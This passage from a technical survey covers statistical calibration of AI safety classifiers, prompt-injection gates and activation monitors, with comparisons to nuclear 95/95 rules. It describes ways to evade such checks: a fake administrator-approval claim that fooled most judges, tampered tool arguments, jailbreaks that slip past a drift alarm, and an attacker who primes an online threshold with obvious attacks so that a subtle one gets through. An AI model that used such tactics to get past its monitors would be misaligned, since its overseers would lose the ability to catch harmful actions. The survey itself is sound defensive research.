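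Ray also attacked the judges by adding a 16-token claim of administrator approval to each of the 35 unsafe instructions. With the threshold fixed at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for eight of the 11 judges in this test. Gemma's rose from 23% to 80%. Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 29% to 14%, though the difference could be due to chance. Calibrating on ordinary unsafe examples does not protect against a change this large.

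### What a gate did to a running agent

The tests above scored fixed lists of items. Ray also ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes without a gate and then again with each of two gates. The gates used fixed thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, so these runs do not test either conformal guarantee, but they show the drawbacks of blocking in use.

Without a gate, 45 attacks (4.7%) succeeded. A gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge reduced this to four, but it blocked 78% of the agent's proposed calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with the 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and let 30 attacks succeed, a reduction that could be due to chance. In the office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, but the gate with the 3-billion-parameter judge still blocked 85% of calls, and task completion fell from 26% to 16%.

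Ray then repeated the 389 episodes from the three groups of tools where attacks had worked, and compared outcomes episode by episode. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and five succeeded only with it. For the more lenient gate, the counts were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking sends the agent down new paths, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. When Ray repeated the episodes without a gate, the number of successful attacks fell from 45 to 38 although nothing had changed.

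### A separate threshold for each kind of argument

The arguments of a tool call carry different risks. For example, text from a web page may properly influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) therefore sets a separate threshold for each argument role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content.

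The gate scores an argument by comparing it with the untrusted text the agent has read and with the user's request. The more the argument resembles the untrusted text, the higher its score. If the score exceeds the threshold for the argument's role, the gate restores a trusted value if there is one and otherwise withholds the argument.

A single limit for the whole call can hide failures in rare roles. About 12% of arguments in the data were targets, so a 1% limit on all arguments could allow about 8% of targets to go wrong. In a test on InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark, a method with an overall limit of 10% let through only 2.9% of arguments with harmful changes, but it let through every target that an attacker had changed.

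Rahman and colleagues limit the share of all arguments with a given role, including harmless ones, that an attacker has changed and the gate has allowed. This differs from the miss rate, which is the share of changed arguments that the gate allows. The two rates are close in their data, where attackers had tampered with 85% to 94% of targets. In ordinary traffic, the first rate would be far lower than the miss rate because many more of the arguments would be harmless. Rahman and colleagues note that calibrating on attacked arguments alone avoids this problem.

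The paper gives both kinds of guarantee. The marginal version applies conformal risk control to each role, and the main experiments use it. The (ε, δ) version picks the most lenient threshold at which the exact binomial upper limit is acceptable. To cover several roles at once, it divides δ equally among them. Task completion was 2 to 3 percentage points lower with a more elaborate division that gave more of δ to the roles where it seemed most useful, so the paper recommends dividing equally.

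The calibration sets were barely large enough for the (ε, δ) guarantee. A 2% limit at 95% confidence needs at least 149 arguments, or 203 per role when δ is divided among three roles. Depending on the language model, the calibration sets held between 145 and 531 targets. No set held more than 22 credentials, so Rahman and colleagues pooled credentials with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers only the pool as a whole, and credentials alone could exceed the limit even if the pool does not.

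The experiments replayed recorded runs of six language models. To test transfer, the researchers calibrated on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tools and tested on the fourth, which gave 24 combinations of model and held-out group. The role-specific thresholds kept the rate within the 2% limit in all 24, and the worst rate was 1.5%. A single fixed threshold met the limit in 14, and fixed thresholds for each role, chosen without conformal calibration, met it in 19.

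A marginal guarantee cannot ensure perfect compliance. A marginal rule that used its full 2% allowance would exceed it in nearly half of calibration draws, even without new tools. The thresholds must have been more cautious than the rule required, and this caution also affected harmless arguments, 42% of which the gate changed or withheld on the unseen tools. In another set of tests, with eight changes of attack or model, role-specific thresholds complied every time whether or not the researchers had chosen them by conformal calibration, so most of the robustness there came from separating the roles.

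Changing the style of attack did more damage, because the score works mainly by spotting text copied from the attacker's message. Without the copied text, one version of the score ranked a tampered target above a harmless one in only 39% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. A single threshold frozen before the change let through 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case. Recalibrated role-specific thresholds reduced this to 0.04%, but the gate changed or withheld 84% of harmless arguments. Because the frozen threshold was also shared across roles, the comparison does not show how role-specific thresholds would have performed without recalibration.

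With no defence, the agents completed 35% of tasks in the recorded runs. The completion rate fell to 10% when the gate rejected every call with a flagged argument, and to 25% when it restored trusted values. Replays cannot show whether a live agent would have found another way to finish the task.

### Guardrails that limit false alarms

Many guardrail studies limit false alarms instead of misses, partly because safe examples are plentiful. Bista and colleagues calibrated email filters on 2,000 legitimate messages. To test how much the result depends on which messages are sampled, they drew smaller samples from the 2,000 and used them to recalibrate a filter based on BERT, an older and smaller language model, to a 1% false-alarm target.

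The average false-alarm rate was 0.6% at every sample size. Its standard deviation across draws was 0.6 percentage points with 100 messages, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. These are about 100%, 50% and 33% of the average, close to the 99%, 44% and 31% predicted by the Beta distribution. Bista and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 legitimate messages and note that with 100, an individual draw can exceed the target. By the binomial formula, this happens in about 37% of draws.

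In the same experiments, averaging GPT-4o's scores over several runs reduced the harm from tied scores. A single run with some randomness in its answers gave 33 distinct scores and caught 28.5% of phishing and spam at the calibrated threshold. Averaging three such runs gave 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%, while the false-alarm rate stayed at about 0.5%. Breaking ties at random also raised detection for GPT-4o's non-random scores from 56% to 80%, but the decision on 17% of emails then depended on a random number.

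The false-alarm rate sometimes exceeded the target when the calibration and test mail came from different sources. When BERT was calibrated on legitimate mail from one public collection and tested on another, its false-alarm rate was 2.1%, about twice the target. GPT-4o's rate reached 1.7% with the two collections swapped.

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used the stricter (ε, δ) guarantee for false alarms. The audited monitors raise an alarm when they detect a warning sign in a language model's internal activations. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 5% or 10% with 95% confidence, Gao applied the exact binomial rule to safe examples and set the threshold near the top of their scores.

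The four tests ranged from 372 independent safe examples, for predicting whether a model will refuse a request, to 23, for predicting whether a web agent will fail at its task. The rule needs 59 examples for a 5% limit and 29 for a 10% limit, so with 23 it gave no usable threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao rightly does not report the resulting 0% false-alarm rate as a success. In Ray's experiment, by contrast, too few unsafe examples forced the gate to block everything.

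On AgentDojo, each example was a case with ten sampled attempts at the same task. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for the case, so Gao calibrated on the highest score among the safe attempts to account for false alarms, which accumulate over ten attempts just as misses do. Schirmer and colleagues had already used a unit larger than a single step. By Gao's account, they applied both conformal and high-probability risk control to a program that checks a language model's output as it appears, and flagged the whole output if any step crossed the threshold. Gao objects that an agent may produce several outputs for one task, while the person reviewing alarms deals with tasks.

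The AgentDojo thresholds produced more false alarms than expected. With 100 safe calibration cases and a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, the (ε, δ) rule sets the threshold at the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth-highest, so the false-alarm rate should average about 5%. Gao therefore expected about four false alarms in 75 safe test cases. The main activation monitor raised 14 (18.7%), and a monitor that also used the visible text raised 15.

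Gao used the beta-binomial distribution, which accounts for the luck of the calibration draw, and found that 14 or more false alarms would occur only 0.17% of the time. Gao concludes that the calibration and test cases came from different distributions. Related cases may also have contributed, because several cases within a set can share a user's task, although Gao kept the tasks in the two sets separate.

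Limiting false alarms did not limit misses. One AgentDojo monitor ranked an unsafe attempt above a safe one in 92% of pairs, but at the threshold for a 5% false-alarm limit, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. The main monitors caught one or two. At the same limit, the best monitors caught 64% in the test on high-stakes inputs and 72% in the test on refusals, and raised false alarms on fewer than 3% of safe examples.

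### When the same danger arrives in another format

A guardrail trained on chat prompts may later have to judge an agent's log of tool calls. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested six public guardrails on one benchmark of agent logs and two that require the guardrail to apply a written policy. For every guardrail, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy exceeded 30 percentage points on at least one of the three benchmarks.

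The effect of the change in format is clearest in the smallest guardrail. Its gap was between 2 and 9 points on eight ordinary tests with prompts and responses, but between 40 and 49 points on the three unfamiliar benchmarks. Pham and colleagues then retrained it on 1,000 safety cases, each rewritten as a prompt, a response, a conversation and two kinds of agent log. The gap on the unfamiliar benchmarks fell to between 6 and 10 points.

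Conformal calibration works even with inaccurate confidence scores, provided their distribution is the same in calibration and in use. But a confidence gap that grows from 5 points to 45 suggests that the distribution changes, so a developer should not expect a threshold calibrated on prompts to keep its miss rate on agent logs. The experiment reports confidence gaps and overall accuracy, not misses at a calibrated threshold, so it does not measure how much the miss rate would change.

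### Limits on the share of bad items among those accepted

Two other studies from 2026 use (ε, δ) thresholds for gates that are not strictly safety classifiers. These thresholds limit the share of bad items among those the gate accepts. For a safety classifier, this would be the share of unsafe inputs among those it lets through, which depends heavily on how common unsafe inputs are.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied gates that withhold a language model's answer when its score is too low. Kotte points out that some targets require a lot of withholding whatever the method. If a share μ of all answers is wrong and at most α of the released answers may be wrong, the gate must withhold at least

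(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of the answers. For one model that made errors at a rate of 24% when extracting names from news text, a 10% limit meant withholding at least 15.6% of answers, even with a perfect score.

Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, data set, score and target with δ = 10%. At strict targets, Hoeffding's inequality gave a usable threshold in 51 combinations, a Bernstein-type bound in 72 and a method based on betting in 80. Hoeffding's inequality did worst because it is loose when errors are rare. When Kotte applied the thresholds to a different data set on which the model's error rate exceeded the target, the error rate among released answers also exceeded it in 14 of 16 cases.

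Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, built a gate that decides whether a simple model can replace a more accurate one on a given input. Among the inputs sent to the simple model, they limit the share on which it does unacceptably worse. They prefer the (ε, δ) guarantee to a limit on expected risk, because a limit on expected risk can allow frequent violations in individual deployments.

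Uddin and colleagues' argument for the guarantee has a gap, however. They justify it by fixed-sequence testing, which requires the developer to stop at the first failure. Their procedure instead starts with the most lenient threshold and continues past failures until it finds one that passes, which it installs. A bad gate therefore gets many chances to pass, as it does when a developer extends an audit after every failure. Kotte's procedure avoids this problem by starting with the strictest threshold and stopping at the first failure.

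### Which studies support a claim about one threshold

The table compares the guarantees. A "case" is Gao's group of ten attempts at one AgentDojo task.

| Study | Error limited | Guarantee claimed | Calibration examples | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | misses | marginal | 17–18 unsafe | input | blocks everything at 5%; at 10%, Gemma-2-9B misses 1.0% and blocks 78% of safe inputs |
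| Rahman and colleagues | harmful changes let through | marginal in the main tests; (ε, δ) version proved | 145–531 targets | argument of a tool call | within 2% in 24 of 24 tests on unseen tools |
| Bista and colleagues | false alarms | marginal | 2,000 legitimate | email | 0.1% to 0.8% at a 1% target |
| Gao | false alarms | (ε, δ) | 23–372 safe | input, request, case or type of task | up to 20% on AgentDojo at a 10% limit; no threshold with 23 examples |
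| Kotte | errors among released answers | (ε, δ) | about 240–2,170 | answer | limit broken in 14 of 16 transfers |
| Uddin and colleagues | bad substitutions among routed inputs | (ε, δ), with a gap in the proof | about 300 | input | 24% of inputs routed in one setting with a 20% limit |

Gao's and Kotte's procedures and the (ε, δ) version from Rahman and colleagues all support a claim about a single deployed threshold, as long as the calibration examples are independent and later inputs come from the same source. Only the version from Rahman and colleagues concerns attacks getting past a gate, and a developer would have to calibrate on attacked arguments alone for it to limit the miss rate. None of the three limits the chance of a miss over a whole episode.

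The marginal thresholds support weaker claims about a single deployment. If the emails are independent, a threshold that Bista and colleagues calibrated for 1% on 2,000 messages has a false-alarm rate of at most about 1.4% with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would require using the 13th-highest legitimate score instead of the 20th, which would reduce the average false-alarm rate to about 0.65% and let more phishing through. For Rahman and colleagues' targets, a marginal limit of 2% corresponds to about 3% at 95% confidence. Ray's 10% target corresponds to about 15%, a much larger difference, because only 17 or 18 unsafe examples set the threshold.

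## Use in regulation and in running systems

Nuclear engineers have used the (ε, δ) form for decades under the name 95/95. A reactor design meets the 95/95 criterion when, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the possible courses of an accident stay within a safety limit. Both ε and δ are therefore 5%, as in the running example.

### The 95/95 criterion

One such accident is a pipe break that drains cooling water from the reactor. Engineers simulate it on a computer. For each run, they draw uncertain inputs, such as the starting conditions, at random and record how hot the metal tubes around the fuel become. If the highest temperature in 59 runs is below the limit, the design passes. Fifty-nine is also the fewest unsafe examples needed for a (5%, 5%) threshold, for the same reason. *Rank statistics and bootstrap*, a paper from the body that advises the French nuclear regulator, describes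 this use of Wilks's formula as the standard approach.

Mendizábal Sanz's *Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, describes how the two percentages entered the rules. US rules of 1974 required deliberately pessimistic calculations. In 1989 the NRC, the US regulator, also began to accept realistic calculations if the plant's operator quantified the uncertainty in them and showed a "high probability" of staying within the limits. Its guidance set that probability at 95% but barely mentioned the added uncertainty from running the simulation a limited number of times. The German company GRS brought Wilks's method into these calculations with a confidence level of 95%. Most of the industry followed, and regulators then began to require a stated confidence level.

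Mendizábal Sanz compares two ways to account for the limited number of runs. A regulator can keep the two percentages separate, as 95/95 does, which gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. Alternatively, the regulator can require only that the probability of staying within the limit be 95% on average over the random runs. This is the marginal guarantee, and 19 runs would be enough for it. He prefers the (ε, δ) guarantee because it is almost always stricter when both are set at 95%. The two requirements converge as the number of runs grows, so the choice hardly matters when a simulation can be run many thousands of times, but unsafe examples are rarely that plentiful.

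The 59-run rule is cautious. Hallee and Metzroth (2017), in *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, tested it on a normal distribution whose 95th percentile is 1.645. The rule gave 2.313, which is about 41% too high and close to the 99th percentile. Mendizábal Sanz sees the extra caution as a possible advantage for a regulator, but in a classifier it causes more false blocks for users.

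US rules limit three quantities in this accident: the highest temperature and two measures of how much metal oxidises. A design can meet 95/95 for each quantity separately but fail it for all three together. For example, if each quantity exceeds its limit in 4% of cases, and never at the same time as another, 12% of cases exceed one of the limits. Mendizábal Sanz therefore divides each quantity by its limit and keeps the largest of the three ratios from each run. If that ratio stays below 1 in all 59 runs, the design meets the criterion for all three together. Ray similarly scores an agent's episode by taking the lowest score among its unsafe actions.

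The 95% confidence applies to one set of runs, with the number of runs fixed in advance. If a design exceeds the limit in 5% of cases, it passes a single set of 59 runs 4.8% of the time. An engineer who tries up to ten sets and reports only the first one that passes will get the design approved 39% of the time.

A developer can make the same mistake with a classifier. Suppose they collect ten calibration sets of 59 unsafe examples, compute the lowest score in each, and install the highest of these ten thresholds because it blocks the fewest safe inputs. The true miss rate at that threshold exceeds 5% in 39% of cases. Calibrating once on all 590 examples avoids the problem and still allows a fairly high threshold. Under the (5%, 5%) rule, the threshold can then be the 21st-lowest score, which has an average miss rate of 3.6%.

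### Where the comparison with a classifier stops

Nuclear engineers choose the distributions of their simulation inputs and draw from them independently, so the runs are i.i.d. by design. Unsafe prompts are often not i.i.d., because they come in families and attackers choose the later ones. The closest nuclear equivalent to this problem is a simulation that doesn't match the real reactor. More runs would not reveal the mismatch, so engineers also have to check the simulation against experiments.

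US rules leave some uncertainties out of the 95%. Operators must analyse the whole plausible range of pipe break sizes and locations, rather than assign probabilities to the sizes. A developer could likewise set a separate limit for each known type of attack. This is safer than one limit averaged over an assumed mix of attacks, because nobody knows what mix will arrive.

The biggest difference is how often the 5% applies. A 95/95 analysis concerns an accident that a plant may never have, and the limits leave a margin before damage occurs. A classifier may receive 1,000 unsafe inputs a month, and at a true miss rate of 5% it would miss about 50 of them. The nuclear precedent is a good argument for stating a confidence level, but not for tolerating a 5% miss rate.

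### What published miss rates support

Anthropic's figures for its command classifier are observed miss rates, not bounds. The full system missed 17% of 52 real dangerous actions, or about nine. If the actions are independent, the exact 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is 8% to 30%. The later 7% figure comes from synthetic attacks, so it doesn't narrow this interval. Neither conformal guarantee applies to this yes-or-no classifier.

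Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, gives intervals along with the estimates. In one test, the general-purpose model GPT-4o mini flagged 41 of 49 adversarial prompts, a miss rate of 16% with an upper limit of 29%. It also flagged 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts.

None of these figures is a calibration-conditional bound. A developer who sets a threshold by rank could give readers one by publishing n and k. With n = 99 and k = 5, for example, a reader can work out the 5% average and the 9.0% limit at 95% confidence. The reader would also need to know where the examples came from, how many are near-copies of one another, and whether the developer fixed the rank beforehand.

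### Finding the misses

Random review of allowed inputs can find misses that a team would otherwise seldom see, but it takes a lot of reading. Suppose a million inputs arrive in a month and 1% are unsafe. With a miss rate of 5% and a false-block rate of 1%, the classifier lets through 980,600 inputs, of which 500 are unsafe, or about one in 2,000. Reviewers who read 20,000 randomly chosen allowed inputs would find about ten misses. Even if the team knew exactly how many unsafe inputs the classifier had caught, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate would still run from 2.4% to 8.7%.

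Reviewing a random sample of all traffic is more useful than reviewing only allowed inputs, and it takes about the same effort because 98% of the traffic is allowed. A sample of 20,000 inputs contains about 200 unsafe ones, with caught and missed inputs in their natural proportions. The team can use these unsafe inputs to audit the current threshold or to calibrate the next one.

Reviewers can find misses faster by looking where they expect them, such as among allowed inputs that a second classifier flags. In Leong's tests, the public guardrail Llama Guard flagged 37 of 49 attacks that another classifier had missed. But this kind of search can't measure the miss rate, because it leaves out attacks that both classifiers miss. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with full access to both got both scores below 0.5 for 11 of 20 prompts.

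### Alarms that need no labels

Monitoring scores takes much less work than labelling inputs. Leong tested an alarm that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored sample from normal traffic. The alarm goes off when the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds a preset limit. In 87% of 800 trials, covering four classifiers and five kinds of change, the alarm detected the change and did not go off on a matching stream without the change. With the 100-score window, detection took about 40 inputs on average.

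Most of these trials added harmful prompts to a stream that had been harmless, so they tested whether the alarm detects a change in the mix of traffic, not a rise in the miss rate. A successful attack makes an unsafe input score like a safe one, which leaves little for the alarm to detect. Leong sent 22 such attacks to the classifier they were designed to fool, and the alarm failed to detect them in 38 of 40 trials. Variety in harmless prompts also caused false alarms, and the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when those prompts came from five sources.

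After an alarm, Leong's system tries to correct the calibration without new labels. It trains a model to tell old inputs from new ones and uses that model to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs. For three of the four classifiers, the correction had almost no effect, and the system gave no warning of this. The model separated old and new inputs perfectly, so every calibration example received the same minimum weight.

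Compressing the classifier's internal representation of each input to 32 numbers helped on a collection of real jailbreaks. With Llama Guard, the set of possible labels included the true one for 88.5% of inputs, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. Leong claims no guarantee for this method, and the theory behind weighting doesn't cover this test because the calibration examples were all harmless and the new inputs were all harmful.

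A classifier can also stop producing scores. When responses were limited to 16 tokens, the reasoning models o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no valid score for any of 100 prompts, because their hidden reasoning used up the limit. If a program assigns empty responses a default score below the threshold, it will let all these inputs through. Calibrating under the same token limit would expose the problem, because the threshold would fall to the default score and the classifier would block all these inputs, so the danger comes from changing the limit after calibration. Leong recommends treating an empty response as a failure.

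### Recalibrating every month

Most of the theory, including Zwart's exact results, concerns a classifier calibrated only once. A team that recalibrates draws a new calibration set each time, and any of these sets can produce a threshold that misses too many unsafe inputs. With 99 fresh unsafe examples a month and the threshold at the second-lowest score, the true miss rate exceeds 5% in 3.9% of months. The chance of at least one such month in a year is 38%.

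To be 95% confident in all 12 months at once, the team divides δ by 12. The union bound justifies this even if successive calibration sets share examples. The table gives the smallest calibration set for each period at ε = 5%, with 95% confidence over the whole year.

| Recalibrations per year | δ for each period | Fewest unsafe examples per period | Total if all are new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 | 59 |
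| 4 | 1.25% | 86 | 344 |
| 12 | 0.42% | 107 | 1,284 |
| 52 | 0.096% | 136 | 7,072 |
| 365 | 0.014% | 174 | 63,510 |

The number of examples needed per period grows slowly, but 99 are no longer enough for monthly recalibration. If the deployment has no planned end, the team can make δ smaller each period so that the total never exceeds 5%, for example by using 0.05/(j(j + 1)) in period j. The first period then needs 72 examples and the twelfth needs 157. Similarly, Leong notes that a false-alarm limit for each window doesn't hold over a long run, and suggests an error budget of this kind as one solution.

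A team that cares only about its yearly total may not need high confidence in each month's miss rate. Suppose 1,000 unsafe inputs arrive each month and the team sets its threshold at the standard rank, the fifth-lowest of 99 calibration scores. The expected number of misses is 600 a year, whether or not the team recalibrates. The standard deviation is about 261 misses with one threshold for the whole year, but about 79 with a fresh, independent calibration each month, because good and bad calibrations partly cancel out, as they do across many separately calibrated deployments. With monthly recalibration, the yearly total therefore tends to fall closer to the average described by the marginal guarantee.

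Collecting fresh examples is worth the effort mainly when the source of unsafe inputs is changing. If the source is stable, the team should add the new examples to the old ones instead of replacing them, since a larger calibration set makes every later threshold more reliable.

### Thresholds that adjust to feedback

Online methods move the threshold a little after each result instead of recalculating it from a calibration set. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use one called conformal decision theory, which Lekeufack and colleagues introduced. Applied to a classifier's threshold τ, with a step size η, its rule is:

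- after a caught unsafe input, raise τ by ηε;
- after a missed one, lower τ by η(1 − ε).

At ε = 5%, one miss therefore lowers the threshold as much as 19 catches raise it.

The guarantee follows from adding up the steps. After T unsafe inputs and M misses, the threshold has risen by η(εT − M), so

M = εT + (starting threshold − current threshold)/η.

The threshold can't fall far below the lowest possible score, because below that score the classifier blocks everything and misses nothing. If scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold starts at 0.4 and η is 0.01, there can be at most 90 misses among the first 1,000 unsafe inputs (9%) and 540 among the first 10,000 (5.4%). This bound on the miss rate approaches 5% as inputs accumulate. It requires no assumption about where the inputs come from, so it holds even against an attacker. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced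 in 2021, also guarantees a long-run average error rate, but it adjusts the target error level instead of the threshold.

This average is taken over time in a single deployment, so the operator does experience it. However, it gives no guarantee for the threshold in use today or for the misses in any particular week. An attacker can also exploit it. In the example, the attacker sends 200 obvious attacks, which are all caught and raise the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5. A subtler attack may then get through. If nineteen attempts are caught for each one that succeeds, the miss rate stays at exactly 5%.

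The method also depends on knowing which unsafe inputs got through. Suppose a team notices only one miss in ten and updates the threshold using only the unsafe inputs it knows about. The rule pushes the known miss rate towards 5%, or one known miss for every 19 catches. Each known miss corresponds to nine unnoticed ones, so the true miss rate is 10 in 29, or 34%.

Overman and Bayati apply the online rule to an AI agent instead of a classifier. Several weaker overseers score each action the agent might take, and the system penalises actions whose scores differ from those of a safe default, such as doing nothing. The rule sets the weight of this penalty. In tests on text-based games and on coding tasks with an agent made to act against its users, the rate of violations closely matched the targets.

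The rule updates after every action, so it limits the share of all actions that cause harm, not the miss rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that get through. If 1% of an agent's proposals are harmful and the target is 5%, the agent meets the target without any oversight, so the system will keep weakening the penalty. To control the miss rate, the operator should update only on harmful proposals, including those nobody noticed at the time.

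A random sample of traffic can supply this feedback. Reviewers label the whole sample, and the team updates the threshold only on the unsafe inputs they find. The bound then applies to the sample, and the miss rate on the rest of the traffic should be similar. But feedback arrives slowly, because 20,000 reviews a month turn up only about 200 unsafe inputs. With the step size above, the bound on the miss rate is 25% after one month and 6.7% after a year. A step size of 0.1 would lower the bound to 7% after one month, but every miss would then lower the threshold by almost 0.1, which could make the false-block rate jump.
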